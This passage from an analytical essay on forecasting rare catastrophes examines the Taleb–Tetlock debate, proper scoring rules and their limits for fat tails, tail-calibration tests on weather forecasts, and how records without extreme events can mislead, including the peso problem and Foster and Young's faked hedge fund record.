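These figures assume that forecasters can tell real threats from harmless ones equally well whether 1% or 30% are real. Tetlock and his co-authors, however, write that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested whether their ways of selecting and training people produce teams that can handle tail risks. If d-prime fell to 0.25, catching half the real threats would mean false alarms in 40% of harmless cases, and an alarm would raise the chance that a threat is real from 1%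 to only 1.2%.

These are large concessions. The complementarity argument shows how valuable accurate forecasts of rare threats would be, but not whether anyone can make them. The tournament researchers add, reasonably, that the critics don't know where the benefit ends either.

Taleb and his co-authors had already raised an objection to alarm systems in 2020. They wrote that when the tail index is 2 or less, the usual calculations for judging an alarm that predicts averages break down, and that they knew of no substitute based on extreme value theory. The ROC argument uses yes-or-no questions, such as "Did more than a million people die?", which limits the damage. The share of such events that a forecaster caught is a valid measure whatever the tail index, but there are too few events to estimate a forecaster's true rate precisely. A forecaster who caught three out of three could have a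 true rate of only 40%, since the chance of three catches in a row would still be 6%.

In their 2023 rejoinder, the critics accept "false positive" as a useful term in medicine but reject it in insurance and risk management, which rely on the whole distribution. For some precautions this is clearly right. A family that insures its house for thirty years and never has a fire has not responded to thirty false alarms. The Dutch build their dykes for extreme sea levels and maintain them in calm years. But governments can impose and lift other precautions as needed, such as quarantines for travelers after reports of a new disease. If the disease turns out to be harmless, the quarantine was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and too many false alarms will make the next quarantine harder to impose.

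### Precaution without probabilities

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo want governments to act early against threats like pandemics, without waiting for good data. They think uncertainty strengthens the case for caution, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off before takeoff. They ask for "evidence of no harm" before relaxing precautions, but only for threats to survival that multiply through a whole system, and they admit that some risk claims are frivolous.

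Tetlock and his co-authors focused on this limit, because somebody has to decide which claims are frivolous. People have told worst-case stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If nobody may ask how likely such stories are, anyone with a frightening enough story can block any technology. If the critics reject some stories as too implausible, they are making an unstated probability judgment. In April 2020, Tetlock wrote more bluntly that people who refuse to put probabilities on tail risks cannot set sensible priorities.

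Taleb's rule can sort some risks without estimating probabilities, and the reply gives it too little credit for this. Ioannidis had compared the risk that COVID-19 posed to people under 65 with the risk of driving to work. The 2020 paper points out that car accidents are not contagious. Infections cause more infections, so a risk that is small for each person can still be enormous for a society. We can see this difference without estimating the chance of a pandemic.

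But the rule can't rank threats within the class. A health ministry may hear about dozens of outbreaks of contagious disease in a year, and it can't close the border for each one. A government also has to judge whether a new technology belongs in the class, and experts may disagree about that for years.

How much the unstated probability matters depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose that a precaution would prevent the whole loss. It is then worth its price, on average, if the probability of the threat is greater than the cost divided by the average loss if the threat is real. Take the superforecasters in the top row of the table. After an alarm the chance of a real threat is 3.1%, and without one it is 0.6%. There are three cases:

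- If the precaution costs 0.1% of the loss, the government should take it whether or not the alarm sounds.
- If it costs 2%, the government should take it only after an alarm. An alarm from regular forecasters, at 1.6%, would not be enough.
- If it costs 10%, the government should not take it in either case.

Most of the measures Taleb favors impose very little burden. He and his co-authors recommend monitoring travelers, preventing gatherings where one person infects many, and wearing masks, and they describe lockdowns as a consequence of failing to do these things early. When a measure's burden is so small compared with the possible loss, arguing over whether the threat has a 0.5% or 3% chance of occurring is a waste of time. The tournament researchers' objection is much stronger against burdensome measures, including lockdowns.

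Taleb and his co-authors would not accept this calculation for a pandemic. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails if the average loss is infinite or the loss would be permanent ruin, as it would for someone offered money to play Russian roulette. That is a strong reason not to treat extinction as just another loss. But a literally infinite loss would justify spending any amount to reduce any such threat, however improbable. A government that could afford to reduce only one of two such threats couldn't choose between them without at least a rough idea of which is more likely or which it can reduce more cheaply.

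### From an error in probability to an error in size

The 2023 rejoinder repeats the distinction between the probability of passing a threshold and the expected loss above it. Its new result is that a forecaster's error about the size of the loss may have no limit, while the error about its probability is always limited because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

For a power law, the chance of passing a size K is p = (L/K)^α, where L again sets the scale. Solving for K gives

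K = L × p^(−1/α).

Suppose an insurer wants enough money to cover its losses in all but the worst 1% of years. A forecaster says the chance of losing more than $10 billion in a year is 1%, so the insurer sets aside $10 billion. The true chance is 2%. The Brier score will barely register the mistake, since its expected cost is 0.01², or 0.0001. The amount the insurer needed is $10 billion × 2^(1/α):

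| Tail index α | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | $12.6 billion |
| 1.1 | $18.8 billion |
| 0.62 (the estimate for epidemics) | $30.6 billion |

Taleb and his co-authors extend their argument from a large error to an unlimited one by treating the probability itself as uncertain. They give it a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, whose first parameter, a, controls how much weight the curve puts near zero. They show that the average of K is finite only if the tail index, α, is greater than 1/a. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, a is 1, so the average is infinite for any tail index of 1 or less, which includes their estimates for pandemics and wars.

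The mathematics is correct, but the infinity comes entirely from probabilities extremely close to zero, where the matching size is enormous. Setting a to 2 makes those probabilities less plausible, and the average is then finite for any index above 0.5, which includes epidemics. When the index is 0.62, a forecaster who was sure that the probability lay between 0.5% and 2% could be wrong about the size by a factor of about nine. An error that large could bankrupt an insurer, but it is finite. The world's population also limits the number of deaths.

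The result also concerns a different question from the one posed in a tournament. An insurer often starts with a probability, such as 1%, and needs to know the corresponding event size, whereas tournament forecasters are given the size ("Will at least 20 people be infected?") and estimate the probability. With a fixed threshold, if a forecaster says 1% when the correct probability is 2%, the error is one percentage point.

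The critics are right, however, to object to vague questions. They point out that a "war" may have 200 casualties or a million, so the word is as unhelpful in a forecast as an undefined AI "catastrophe".

### Warnings, and the difference a forecast makes

Taleb and his co-authors write in the rejoinder that "warning is not predicting". Their 2020 paper gives the example of Anthony Fauci, a leading US public health official, who said in June 2020 that infections could reach 100,000 a day. They regard this as a statement of what might happen if nobody acted, and think it would be silly to mark it wrong if people did act and infections stayed lower.

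The critics are right that a successful warning can look like a bad forecast, but that doesn't exempt warnings from scorekeeping. Tetlock complained in 2019 that someone who says "tail risks are growing" can take credit for almost any later surprise. People who give many warnings might at least say what they expect to happen if nobody acts and which signs should appear first. Others could check some of those signs even if the disaster never came.

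Tetlock and his co-authors hope that tournament questions can supply early warning signs. A small naval clash in the South China Sea, for example, might be an early indicator of a war between China and the United States, which they say could kill 600 million people. A clash is a useful indicator only if clashes are much more common before a war than at other times. Some incidents lead to no war, as with the fatal stabbing of a coast guard officer in 2011. If clashes happened in 90% of the years before a war and in 30% of other years, seeing one would raise a 1% chance of war to about 3%. The proposal is sensible but unproven, because there have been too few great-power wars to provide good figures of this kind.

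The critics then ask whether improving an estimate of the chance of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. The tournament researchers had used an example in which a president's estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 rises from 1% to 10% after intelligence briefings. By the rule for precautions above, going from 15% to 17% changes the decision only if the precaution costs between 15% and 17% of the loss it would prevent. Going from 1% to 10% changes it for any cost between 1% and 10% of that loss, which covers far more of the measures a government might consider. Each side picked numbers that suited its case, and no tournament has shown that its methods would have moved anyone from 1% to 10% in 2019.

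The evidence that precision improves accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it improves decisions. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasts makes them less accurate, but they did not study how people used the forecasts. Taleb and his co-authors, some of whom work in insurance, say that in their experience decision-makers handle probabilities badly. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), a paper on forecasting by AI systems, raises a related worry that neither side had discussed: people told that a risk is low may treat it as zero and take more risks. The paper agrees with Tetlock that short-run forecasting and planning for systemic risks are complementary, but says that current scoring methods penalize forecasters too little for ignoring tail risks.

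The remaining exchanges are weaker. Tetlock and his co-authors challenged Taleb to publish the results of his strategies for profiting from market crashes. Taleb is affiliated with Universa, an investment firm that runs such strategies. He and his co-authors answered that qualified investors could already see the audited returns and, correctly, that one firm's record would prove nothing about the mathematics. They then asked why superforecasters aren't rich if they are so good. But a forecaster can be well calibrated on whether a foreign leader will fall by June and have no way to make money from it. Wealth is also an even noisier measure of skill than the trading record, which they had declined to discuss.

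Taleb and Tetlock also disagree about how to read their 2013 paper. Taleb now says that it means "the exact opposite" of complementarity, and that this is why he refused to take part in the IARPA tournament. Tetlock had invited him to help design exercises sensitive to tail risks. In the abstract, they write that binary bets are a dangerous hedge for open-ended exposures. They don't say there whether better binary forecasts are useful for anything else, so the abstract is consistent with both men's present views.

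Despite these disagreements, both sides accept that people can forecast yes/no questions with skill and that the Brier score is a suitable measure of that skill. Both also think that predicting the size of a catastrophe requires a different kind of forecast, and that governments should prepare more for systemic risks. They still disagree about whether skill on ordinary questions helps with rare and extreme ones, and about who should have to provide the evidence. It seems fair to ask the tournament researchers for it, since they are the ones offering the skill.

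### Later evidence from nuclear proliferation

The tournament researchers have since produced some evidence on slower and rarer events. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists in world politics for the chances that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024) and drew ROC curves from them in a follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024).

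The curves for nuclear weapons are far better than the hypothetical ones in the 2022 reply. If a government had acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast reached 30%, it would have caught 82% of the real cases and responded to false alarms in 4% of the others. At a base rate of 1%, an alarm that accurate would mean a 17% chance of a real threat, compared with 3.1% for an alarm based on the superforecasters' curve.

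A common summary of an ROC curve is the area under it. This is the chance that a randomly chosen real case got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The superforecasters' hypothetical curve has an area of 0.76. The measured areas were:

| | 5-year forecasts | 25-year forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
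| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

So it is possible to forecast some uncommon events decades ahead, which counts against a sweeping version of Taleb's argument but is weaker evidence about tail risks. The commentary's table of 25-year forecasts covers 23 places, of which three (India, Pakistan and North Korea) acquired nuclear weapons. That is 13%, which is within the range from which IARPA took its questions, and the result depends on those three countries. Many of the other cases may have been easy. The researchers themselves remark that it is safe to predict Norway will not build a bomb, and almost anyone would have a low rate of false alarms on a list with enough countries like Norway. The specialists gave Iran an average chance of 52%. If all the questions had been that hard, according to the commentary, their expertise would have been worth close to nothing.

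Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons, where a country needs certain technology and its leaders need a motive, and anyone who knows the subject can look for both. They had no such clear advantage on borders, which change for many local reasons. This suggests that long-range skill comes from knowing how a particular process works, and Taleb has always said that understanding the process matters more than a talent for prediction. A generalist's good record on many short-term questions would not show such knowledge.

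None of these forecasts was about how many people a nuclear war might kill. The results also don't show whether the best forecasters on three-month questions are the best on longer ones. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute still lists that as an open question, which it hopes to answer as its forecasts for 2030 resolve.

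## Whether other questions or scoring rules can measure judgment about extremes

A typical tournament question names one threshold, but the organizers could name several. For example, they could ask for the chance that a new pandemic will kill more than 1 million people next year, more than 10 million, and so on. Here are one forecaster's answers, invented for illustration:

| Deaths next year | Probability |
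|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 2% |
| More than 10 million | 0.5% |
| More than 100 million | 0.1% |
| More than 1 billion | 0.02% |

The chance of passing a threshold can't go up as the threshold goes up, so the chance of passing any threshold between 1 million and 10 million deaths must be between 0.5% and 2%. The same reasoning applies between the other thresholds. If 8 billion deaths is the maximum, the four answers together imply that pandemics of more than a million deaths kill between 335,000 and 2.95 million people a year on average. The first answer alone would allow an average anywhere from 20,000 to 160 million.

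Asking about several thresholds provides much more information about a forecaster's judgment than asking about one, and can also expose confusion about what a question means. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included questions about catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity and about extinction, which it defined as a fall to about 5,000 survivors. In a comment on Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Vasco Grilo suggested adding thresholds in between. He suspected that many people who answered the extinction question were really imagining the loss of 99% to 99.99% of the population. A forecaster who gave nearly the same probability to a 99% loss and to extinction would have to explain what happens to the 80 million people still alive after a 99% loss.

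Checking the answers is much harder. A pandemic that killed 30 million people, or a year without a pandemic, would resolve all four questions in the table at once, so they aren't four independent tests. The forecast for the highest threshold may also go unchecked for centuries.

How much that matters depends on the tail index, α. Since the loss that a power law exceeds with probability p is proportional to p^(−1/α), adding up all the losses rarer than p gives a total proportional to p^(1 − 1/α), as long as α is greater than 1. So of the expected loss above the 1-in-100 level, the share that comes from outcomes rarer than 1 in 10,000 is

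(0.0001 / 0.01)^(1 − 1/α) = 0.01^(1 − 1/α).

| Tail index α | Share from outcomes rarer than 1 in 10,000 | Share from outcomes rarer than 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 43% |

If the tail index α is 3, a forecaster whose probabilities are reliable down to 1 in 10,000 has covered nearly all of the expected loss. If α is 1.1, two-thirds of the expected loss comes from outcomes rarer than that. For epidemics, with an estimated index of about 0.62, the largest outcomes dominate the total. A testable ladder therefore works well for moderate tails but poorly for the fattest ones.

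### What a mistake about a small probability costs

Changing the scoring rule might also help. The expected Brier penalty for an error in a probability is the square of the error, so if the true chance is 1% and someone says 0.1%, the penalty is 0.009², or 0.000081. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds a penalty of 0.01, over a hundred times as much. A contestant who wants to win should therefore concentrate on questions with chances near 50%, even if the tenfold error about the rare event would matter far more to a government.

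The logarithmic score is the main alternative. It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so lower is better, and its unit is the nat. It is also a proper scoring rule. The two scores compare as follows:

| True chance | Forecast | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, logarithmic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
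| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0000000081 | 0.00014 |

With the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for mistaking a 1% risk for a 0.1% risk is about 70% of the penalty for mistaking 50% for 60%. This is an improvement on the Brier score, but the penalty still shrinks for rarer events. For a tenfold underestimate, it is roughly 1.4 times the true probability, so it falls a hundredfold between 1% and 0.01%, while the Brier penalty falls ten-thousandfold.

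Both rules also penalize overestimating a small probability more than underestimating it by the same factor. When the true probability is 1%, the expected penalty for saying 10% rather than 1% is five times the penalty for saying 0.1% under the logarithmic score, and a hundred times under the Brier score. Some researchers would like to reverse this for threats to human survival. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue against it because a skewed rule would reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. They would rather give policymakers honest probabilities and let them weigh misses against false alarms. That seems right, since a reader who knows only that a forecast is exaggerated can't tell by how much.

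They do recommend the logarithmic score for existential risks, partly because it gives an infinitely bad score to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. No later forecasts can make up for that score, whereas a long record can offset the same mistake under the Brier score.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't make rare events more frequent. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 unrelated questions, each with a true chance of 1%. One correctly says 1% every time and the other says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, and then the second forecaster wins under both the Brier and logarithmic scores. If even one happens, the first wins under both, so switching to the logarithmic score would never change the winner in this contest. The logarithmic score helps when the rare questions are part of a larger set, because their effect on the Brier average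 would be too small to notice.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecaster could also state a probability for every possible size of loss, which is closer to the kind of forecast that Taleb and his co-authors want. The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for "Will the loss be at most x?" over every x.

A good average score for a forecast distribution is weak evidence that its tail is right. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, for any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score as close as you like to that of the true distribution. The proof requires only mild technical conditions and a set of possible forecasts that includes mixtures and at least one distribution with a heavier tail than the true one.

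The proof mixes two distributions. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a fatter tail, and let the forecast be F with a small probability λ and G otherwise. Far enough out, the mixture has the fat tail of F however small λ is, because the probabilities under G fall faster. If outcomes really came from the mixture, a proper rule would have to score the mixture at least as well as G on average. Nearly all of those outcomes would still come from G, so if the mixture scores worse than G on them, it must score better on the few that come from F. Those few have a weight of only λ, so the mixture's shortfall on outcomes from G must also be small, and it shrinks to zero as λ does.

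A numerical example shows how small it can be. Let losses start at $1 million and follow a power law with α = 3. A forecaster predicts this distribution correctly, except that she assigns a 0.1% chance to the loss coming from a power law with α = 1.1.

| | True distribution | Forecast with the wrong tail |
|---|---|---|
| Expected CRPS | $300,000.00 | $300,000.39 |
| Expected loss above $1 billion | $1.50 | $5,500 |

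The forecast overstates the expected loss above $1 billion by a factor of about 3,700, but its expected CRPS, which has the same unit as the loss, is just 39 cents worse than that of the true distribution. Unlimited data would eventually reveal that difference, but no realistic record would.

Asking the forecaster for the tail index doesn't work either. In the example, the mixture's index is 1.1 even if λ is one in a trillion, and it is 3 only when λ is exactly zero. Expected scores change gradually with λ, so no scoring rule can make the correct index the best answer both when λ is zero and when it is slightly above zero. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under fairly weak conditions, evaluators can't solve this problem by scoring some fixed number of other quantities and calculating the index from them.

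Proper scoring rules do exist for some less extreme quantities, which are often what a bank or insurer needs. One is a high quantile, such as the loss that a company should expect to exceed in one year out of a hundred. That quantile can also be scored together with the expected shortfall, which is the average of the losses beyond it. But Brehmer and Strokorb warn that scores can vary so much from case to case that practical samples are too small to compare two forecasters.

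The result applies to the critics as much as to the tournaments. A specialist in extreme value theory who forecasts whole distributions gives a government more useful information than someone who answers one yes/no question. But if the specialist cites years of excellent scores as proof that the tail of those distributions is accurate, the government should be nearly as skeptical as it would be of a record of good Brier scores. Taleb's advice to reduce the exposure doesn't require anyone to have a strong forecasting record.

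### Giving large outcomes more weight

Scoring only the cases in which something extreme happened rewards people who always predict a calamity, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) gives the example of a weather agency that judges rainfall forecasts only for hours with at least 20 mm of rain. The best strategy is then to forecast every hour as if that much rain were certain.

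Taggart's solution keeps every case and splits the penalty between ranges of values. Suppose the score is the squared error and the evaluator cares about values above 10. If someone forecasts 15 and the outcome is 8, the squared error is 49. Taggart's formula assigns 45 of it to the region above 10 and 4 to the region below. Because the false alarm counts heavily in the score for values above 10, forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating. In a test on artificial data, two forecasting systems had almost the same mean squared error overall, but one was significantly better above 10 and the other below.

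A similar weighting of the CRPS counts only the thresholds above a chosen level. Such scores are good for comparing how well forecasters predict fairly large outcomes. But Brehmer and Strokorb's result also applies to weighted rules. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proves that it still applies when using several scores at once.

### Testing occurrence and severity separately

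Allen and colleagues propose checking the reliability of the tail directly, with two tests above a high threshold.

The test of *occurrence* adds up the forecast probabilities of passing the threshold and compares the total with the number of times it was passed. If the probabilities of more than 15 mm of rain add up to 5 and it rains that much on 8 days, the probabilities were too low.

The test of *severity* uses only the cases that passed the threshold and ranks each outcome within the part of its forecast distribution above the threshold. Suppose a forecast gave a 2% chance of more than 15 mm and a 0.5% chance of more than 20 mm, and exactly 20 mm fell. Given that the rain passed 15 mm, the forecast put a 75% chance on less than 20 mm, so the outcome's rank is 0.75. Over many cases, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and if they bunch up near 1, the forecast tails are too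 thin.

A forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold as the threshold approaches the largest possible value. In practice, researchers check a few high thresholds.

A forecaster who doubles the probability of every loss above some threshold fails on occurrence but passes on severity. The opposite failure is less obvious, and Allen and colleagues illustrate it with a "misinformed forecaster". In a simplified version of their example, half of all years are calm, with an average loss of $1 million, and half are violent, with an average of $10 million. Within each kind of year, losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. The forecaster can't tell which kind of year is coming and picks one at random.

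Losses above $50 million happen in 0.34% of years, and the forecaster's probabilities also average 0.34%, so the forecaster passes the test of how often such losses occur. But almost all of those losses happen in violent years, half of which the forecaster called calm. In those misjudged years, the forecast gives a loss above $50 million only a 1% chance of exceeding $54.6 million, when the real chance is 63%. In the original version, the average loss varies continuously, and as the threshold rises, nearly every outcome falls at the very top of the forecast range.

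(Sorting the forecasts by their stated probability would also expose this forecaster, since large losses are equally common after either forecast. With events this rare, it would take thousands of years of data.)

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement and does not prove skill. For example, a forecaster who issues the correct long-run distribution of rainfall every day will pass without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather.

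Allen and colleagues tried the tests on 81,548 one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The raw forecasts, which came from 51 runs of a weather model, were badly calibrated in the tail, and the calibration got worse at higher thresholds. The researchers then corrected the forecasts statistically in two ways, one using a logistic curve and the other a curve from extreme value theory. Both versions were well calibrated overall, but the logistic version's tails were still much too thin. Its CRPS was about 1% better, though, so an agency that chose by average score would have picked the version that was unreliable for heavy rain.

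The extreme-value version did well on the diagnostic plots, but its results on formal tests were mixed. It failed the severity test at 5 mm and 10 mm and passed at 15 mm, where the occurrence test gave a borderline result (p = 0.04). The tests also treat the observations as independent, although a storm can bring rain to many stations on the same day. Rain of 15 mm is also not very extreme, since a station gets that much on about two days a year.

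### Training models to get the tail right

If a model forecasts extremes unreliably, its developers can try to correct this in training. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried this with three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They first trained three kinds of model to minimize the CRPS alone, then retrained them with an extra term in the objective, either a direct penalty for poor tail calibration or a CRPS that counts only high winds. They set the threshold for high winds at 12.5 meters per second, which about 2.5% of the observations exceeded.

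The changes on new data, compared with ordinary training, were:

| Model | Extra term | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.8% worse |
| | Weighted CRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network with a fixed type of curve | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.1% worse |
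| | Weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.1% worse |
| Generative neural network | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 1.0% worse |
| | Weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |

Improving the simple model's tail forecasts worsened its overall calibration by 187%, but that calibration had been good to begin with, and the absolute loss was smaller than the gain in the tail. Using the weighted CRPS removed about half of the neural networks' tail error with almost no loss elsewhere. Improving tail forecasts can therefore reduce accuracy on ordinary outcomes, but this depends on the model and the method. Weighted scores are also useful at moderately high thresholds, despite the theorem about what they can't guarantee further out.

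Wessel and colleagues also trained each type of neural network 100 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The 100 versions had nearly identical CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. For the networks with a fixed type of curve, it ranged from reasonable to severely wrong. This is worrying for anyone choosing an AI forecaster by its record, because the usual measures would not have shown which versions had good tail calibration.

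The choice of scoring rule also affects AI models on ordinary data. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) adapted general-purpose models for tabular data to several datasets. The models' performance changed with the scoring rule used in training, even though in theory the true distribution gets the best expected score under every strictly proper rule. This is another reason to check which score a forecasting system was trained to optimize, although the study isn't about extremes.

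### Events without a weather record

Tail calibration needs a lot of data. An adviser who made 40 forecasts a year would take about two thousand years to match the European rain study, and even Wessel and colleagues didn't have enough observations to test higher thresholds. The method might work for technological harms that recur often and have measurable sizes, such as service outages or losses from online fraud. It can't test judgment about a war between great powers or the first catastrophe caused by a new technology. Weighted scores have the same problem with such events, because one or two large outcomes would decide the result.

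Karger and colleagues propose several methods that don't need a long series of extreme events. In one, forecasters name the number of deaths that they think has a 1% chance of being exceeded, then the number for 0.1%, and so on. The question writer no longer has to guess which thresholds matter, and the answers are high quantiles, for which proper scoring rules exist.

Another method is to break an unlikely event into steps. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance that someone builds a dangerous pathogen, a 10% chance that it escapes if they do, and a 2% chance that it kills a billion people if it escapes. Multiplying these gives 0.01%. Each estimate is closer to the range in which people have some experience, and others can see which step they disagree with. But errors multiply too, so a forecaster whose estimate is twice as high as it should be at every step will get a final probability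 eight times too high. The first step might resolve within a year, but the last may never be tested because it applies only if the pathogen escapes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build trees of this kind for the debate about AI risk. They were looking for informative questions, though, so the study doesn't show whether trees make estimates of very small probabilities more accurate.

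For questions that won't resolve for decades, Karger and colleagues suggest "reciprocal scoring". They would put forecasters with good records into two separate teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median answer, which gives results within days. The method could reward careful thinking about a question nobody can yet check, but two teams that overlooked the same thing would both score well. Karger and colleagues accept that the scores are only a proxy for accuracy and should be trusted only where they also help to predict real outcomes.

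An evaluator can also test whether an adviser's probabilities are logically consistent, which takes an afternoon and requires no outcomes. For example, the probability of a war in the next three years can't be lower than the probability of a war in the second of those years, yet people's answers often break rules of this kind. Failing such a test is good evidence against someone's small probabilities, but passing it shows only that the probabilities are consistent with each other.

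The hardest thing to establish is whether anyone can tell one tiny probability from another. People tend to ignore very unlikely events until somebody asks about them, and then to overestimate their probability. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris give the example of 0.001% and 0.000001%, which differ by a factor of a thousand. If forecasters can't distinguish the two, a cautious government might have to treat the smaller as the larger. In 2023, the institute planned to test this by checking whether top forecasters contradict themselves, and by asking them to compare a risk with a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

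It also planned to use simulated worlds in which the researchers know the true probabilities. Karger and colleagues had suggested similar simulations as practice for judgments below 1%, including some worlds that stay close to their long-term trends and others where change reinforces itself. A computer can run such a world a million times, which solves the shortage of data. However, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a century of research has shown it is very hard to make training in one subject carry over to another. Simulations could show whether a forecaster can work out a small probability from a known mechanism, but with a new technology, experts may still disagree about what the mechanism is.

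## What a record shows when nothing extreme happened, and when someone called a shock

A government choosing an adviser usually has only a few years of forecasts to go on, and often no shock happened in those years. Suppose two advisers give identical answers to every routine question about a country's economy and disagree only about how likely its fixed exchange rate is to break. The worried adviser puts the chance at 5% a year and the relaxed adviser at 0.5%.

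To see how strongly an event favors one of them, divide the probability that one adviser gave it by the probability that the other gave it:

| What happens | Worried adviser's probability | Relaxed adviser's probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four quiet years | 81% | 98% | 1.2 to 1 for the relaxed adviser |
| Fifty quiet years | 8% | 78% | 10 to 1 for the relaxed adviser |
| A break in a given year | 5% | 0.5% | 10 to 1 for the worried adviser |

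Four years without a break are very weak evidence about which adviser is right. A government that began by thinking the worried and relaxed advisers equally likely to be right would have put the yearly chance of a break at 2.75%, and should now put it at 2.54%. It would take about fifty years without a break to favor the relaxed adviser as strongly as a single break would favor the worried one.

More routine questions wouldn't help tell the two advisers apart, because both give the same answers to them. Real advisers would differ on some routine questions, and the one who did better might also deserve more trust about the exchange rate if the skill carries over. Routine questions can't show whether it does. The arithmetic is the same for a pandemic, a break in the pace of AI progress, or any other event that one adviser rates at 5% and the other at 0.5%.

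### The peso problem

Economists have the same difficulty when they judge markets, and call it the peso problem. Mexico kept the peso fixed against the dollar for more than twenty years, yet in the 1970s Mexican bank deposits paid much more interest than comparable American ones. Savers seemed to be turning down an easy profit. Milton Friedman, who usually gets credit for the term, reasoned that they feared a devaluation. Mexico let the peso float in 1976, and it fell 46%.

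Suppose savers had seen a 10% chance each year that the currency would fall by 40%. They would have expected an average fall of 4%, and so wanted about four percentage points of extra interest. In every year without a devaluation, a researcher would have found that they had overestimated the fall by four points. After ten such years the savers would have looked badly biased, even though, if they were right, there was a 35% chance of ten years without a devaluation. Anyone who had collected the extra interest for those ten years and then suffered the actual fall of 46% would have ended up about 20% behind someone who kept their money in dollars. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) says that prices that allow for an extreme outcome can make markets look flawed when they are not.

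The peso problem can also become an excuse, since anyone whose fears never come true can say that the sample was too short. The excuse gets weaker with each quiet year, and it weakens faster when the stated probability is higher. If a shock had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of twenty quiet years in a row would be about one in eight. The excuse can't be tested this way if the forecaster never gave a probability.

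### How to fake an excellent record

A record with no extreme event makes savers in a peso problem look worse than they are, but fund managers can use such a record to look better. Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no investment skill can imitate the returns of an excellent one and will often go undetected for years.

Their example is a manager called Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by at least 10 percentage points a year. Oz proceeds as follows:

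1. Oz sells about 111 options. Each one pays the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens by the end of the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. At a fair price of $100,000 each, the options bring in about $11 million.
2. Oz puts the whole $111 million into Treasury bills that yield 4%. This is enough to pay every buyer if the event happens.
3. There is a 90% chance that it doesn't happen. The fund then has $115.5 million, a gain of 15.5%. Otherwise Oz pays the buyers, and the investors are left with about $4.5 million.

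The average result is about $104 million, roughly what the investors could have earned by buying Treasury bills themselves. But Oz charges the usual hedge fund fees, 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any gains above the benchmark. The fund has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and Oz can expect to earn over $19 million in that time.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose the manager has w dollars and wants to end the year with xw, after allowing for whatever the benchmark earned. The manager sells xw options that each pay $1 with probability 1 − 1/x, at a fair price of 1 − 1/x. The sale raises xw − w, so the fund holds xw and can pay every buyer. With probability 1/x, the options expire worthless and the fund keeps xw; otherwise it loses everything. On average, the fund ends with (1/x) × xw = w, which is what a manager with no skill should produce.

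To beat the benchmark by a fraction α every year for T years, the trick has to work T times in a row, which has a probability of (1 + α)^(−T). Foster and Young give these chances of avoiding exposure:

| Yearly gain over the benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

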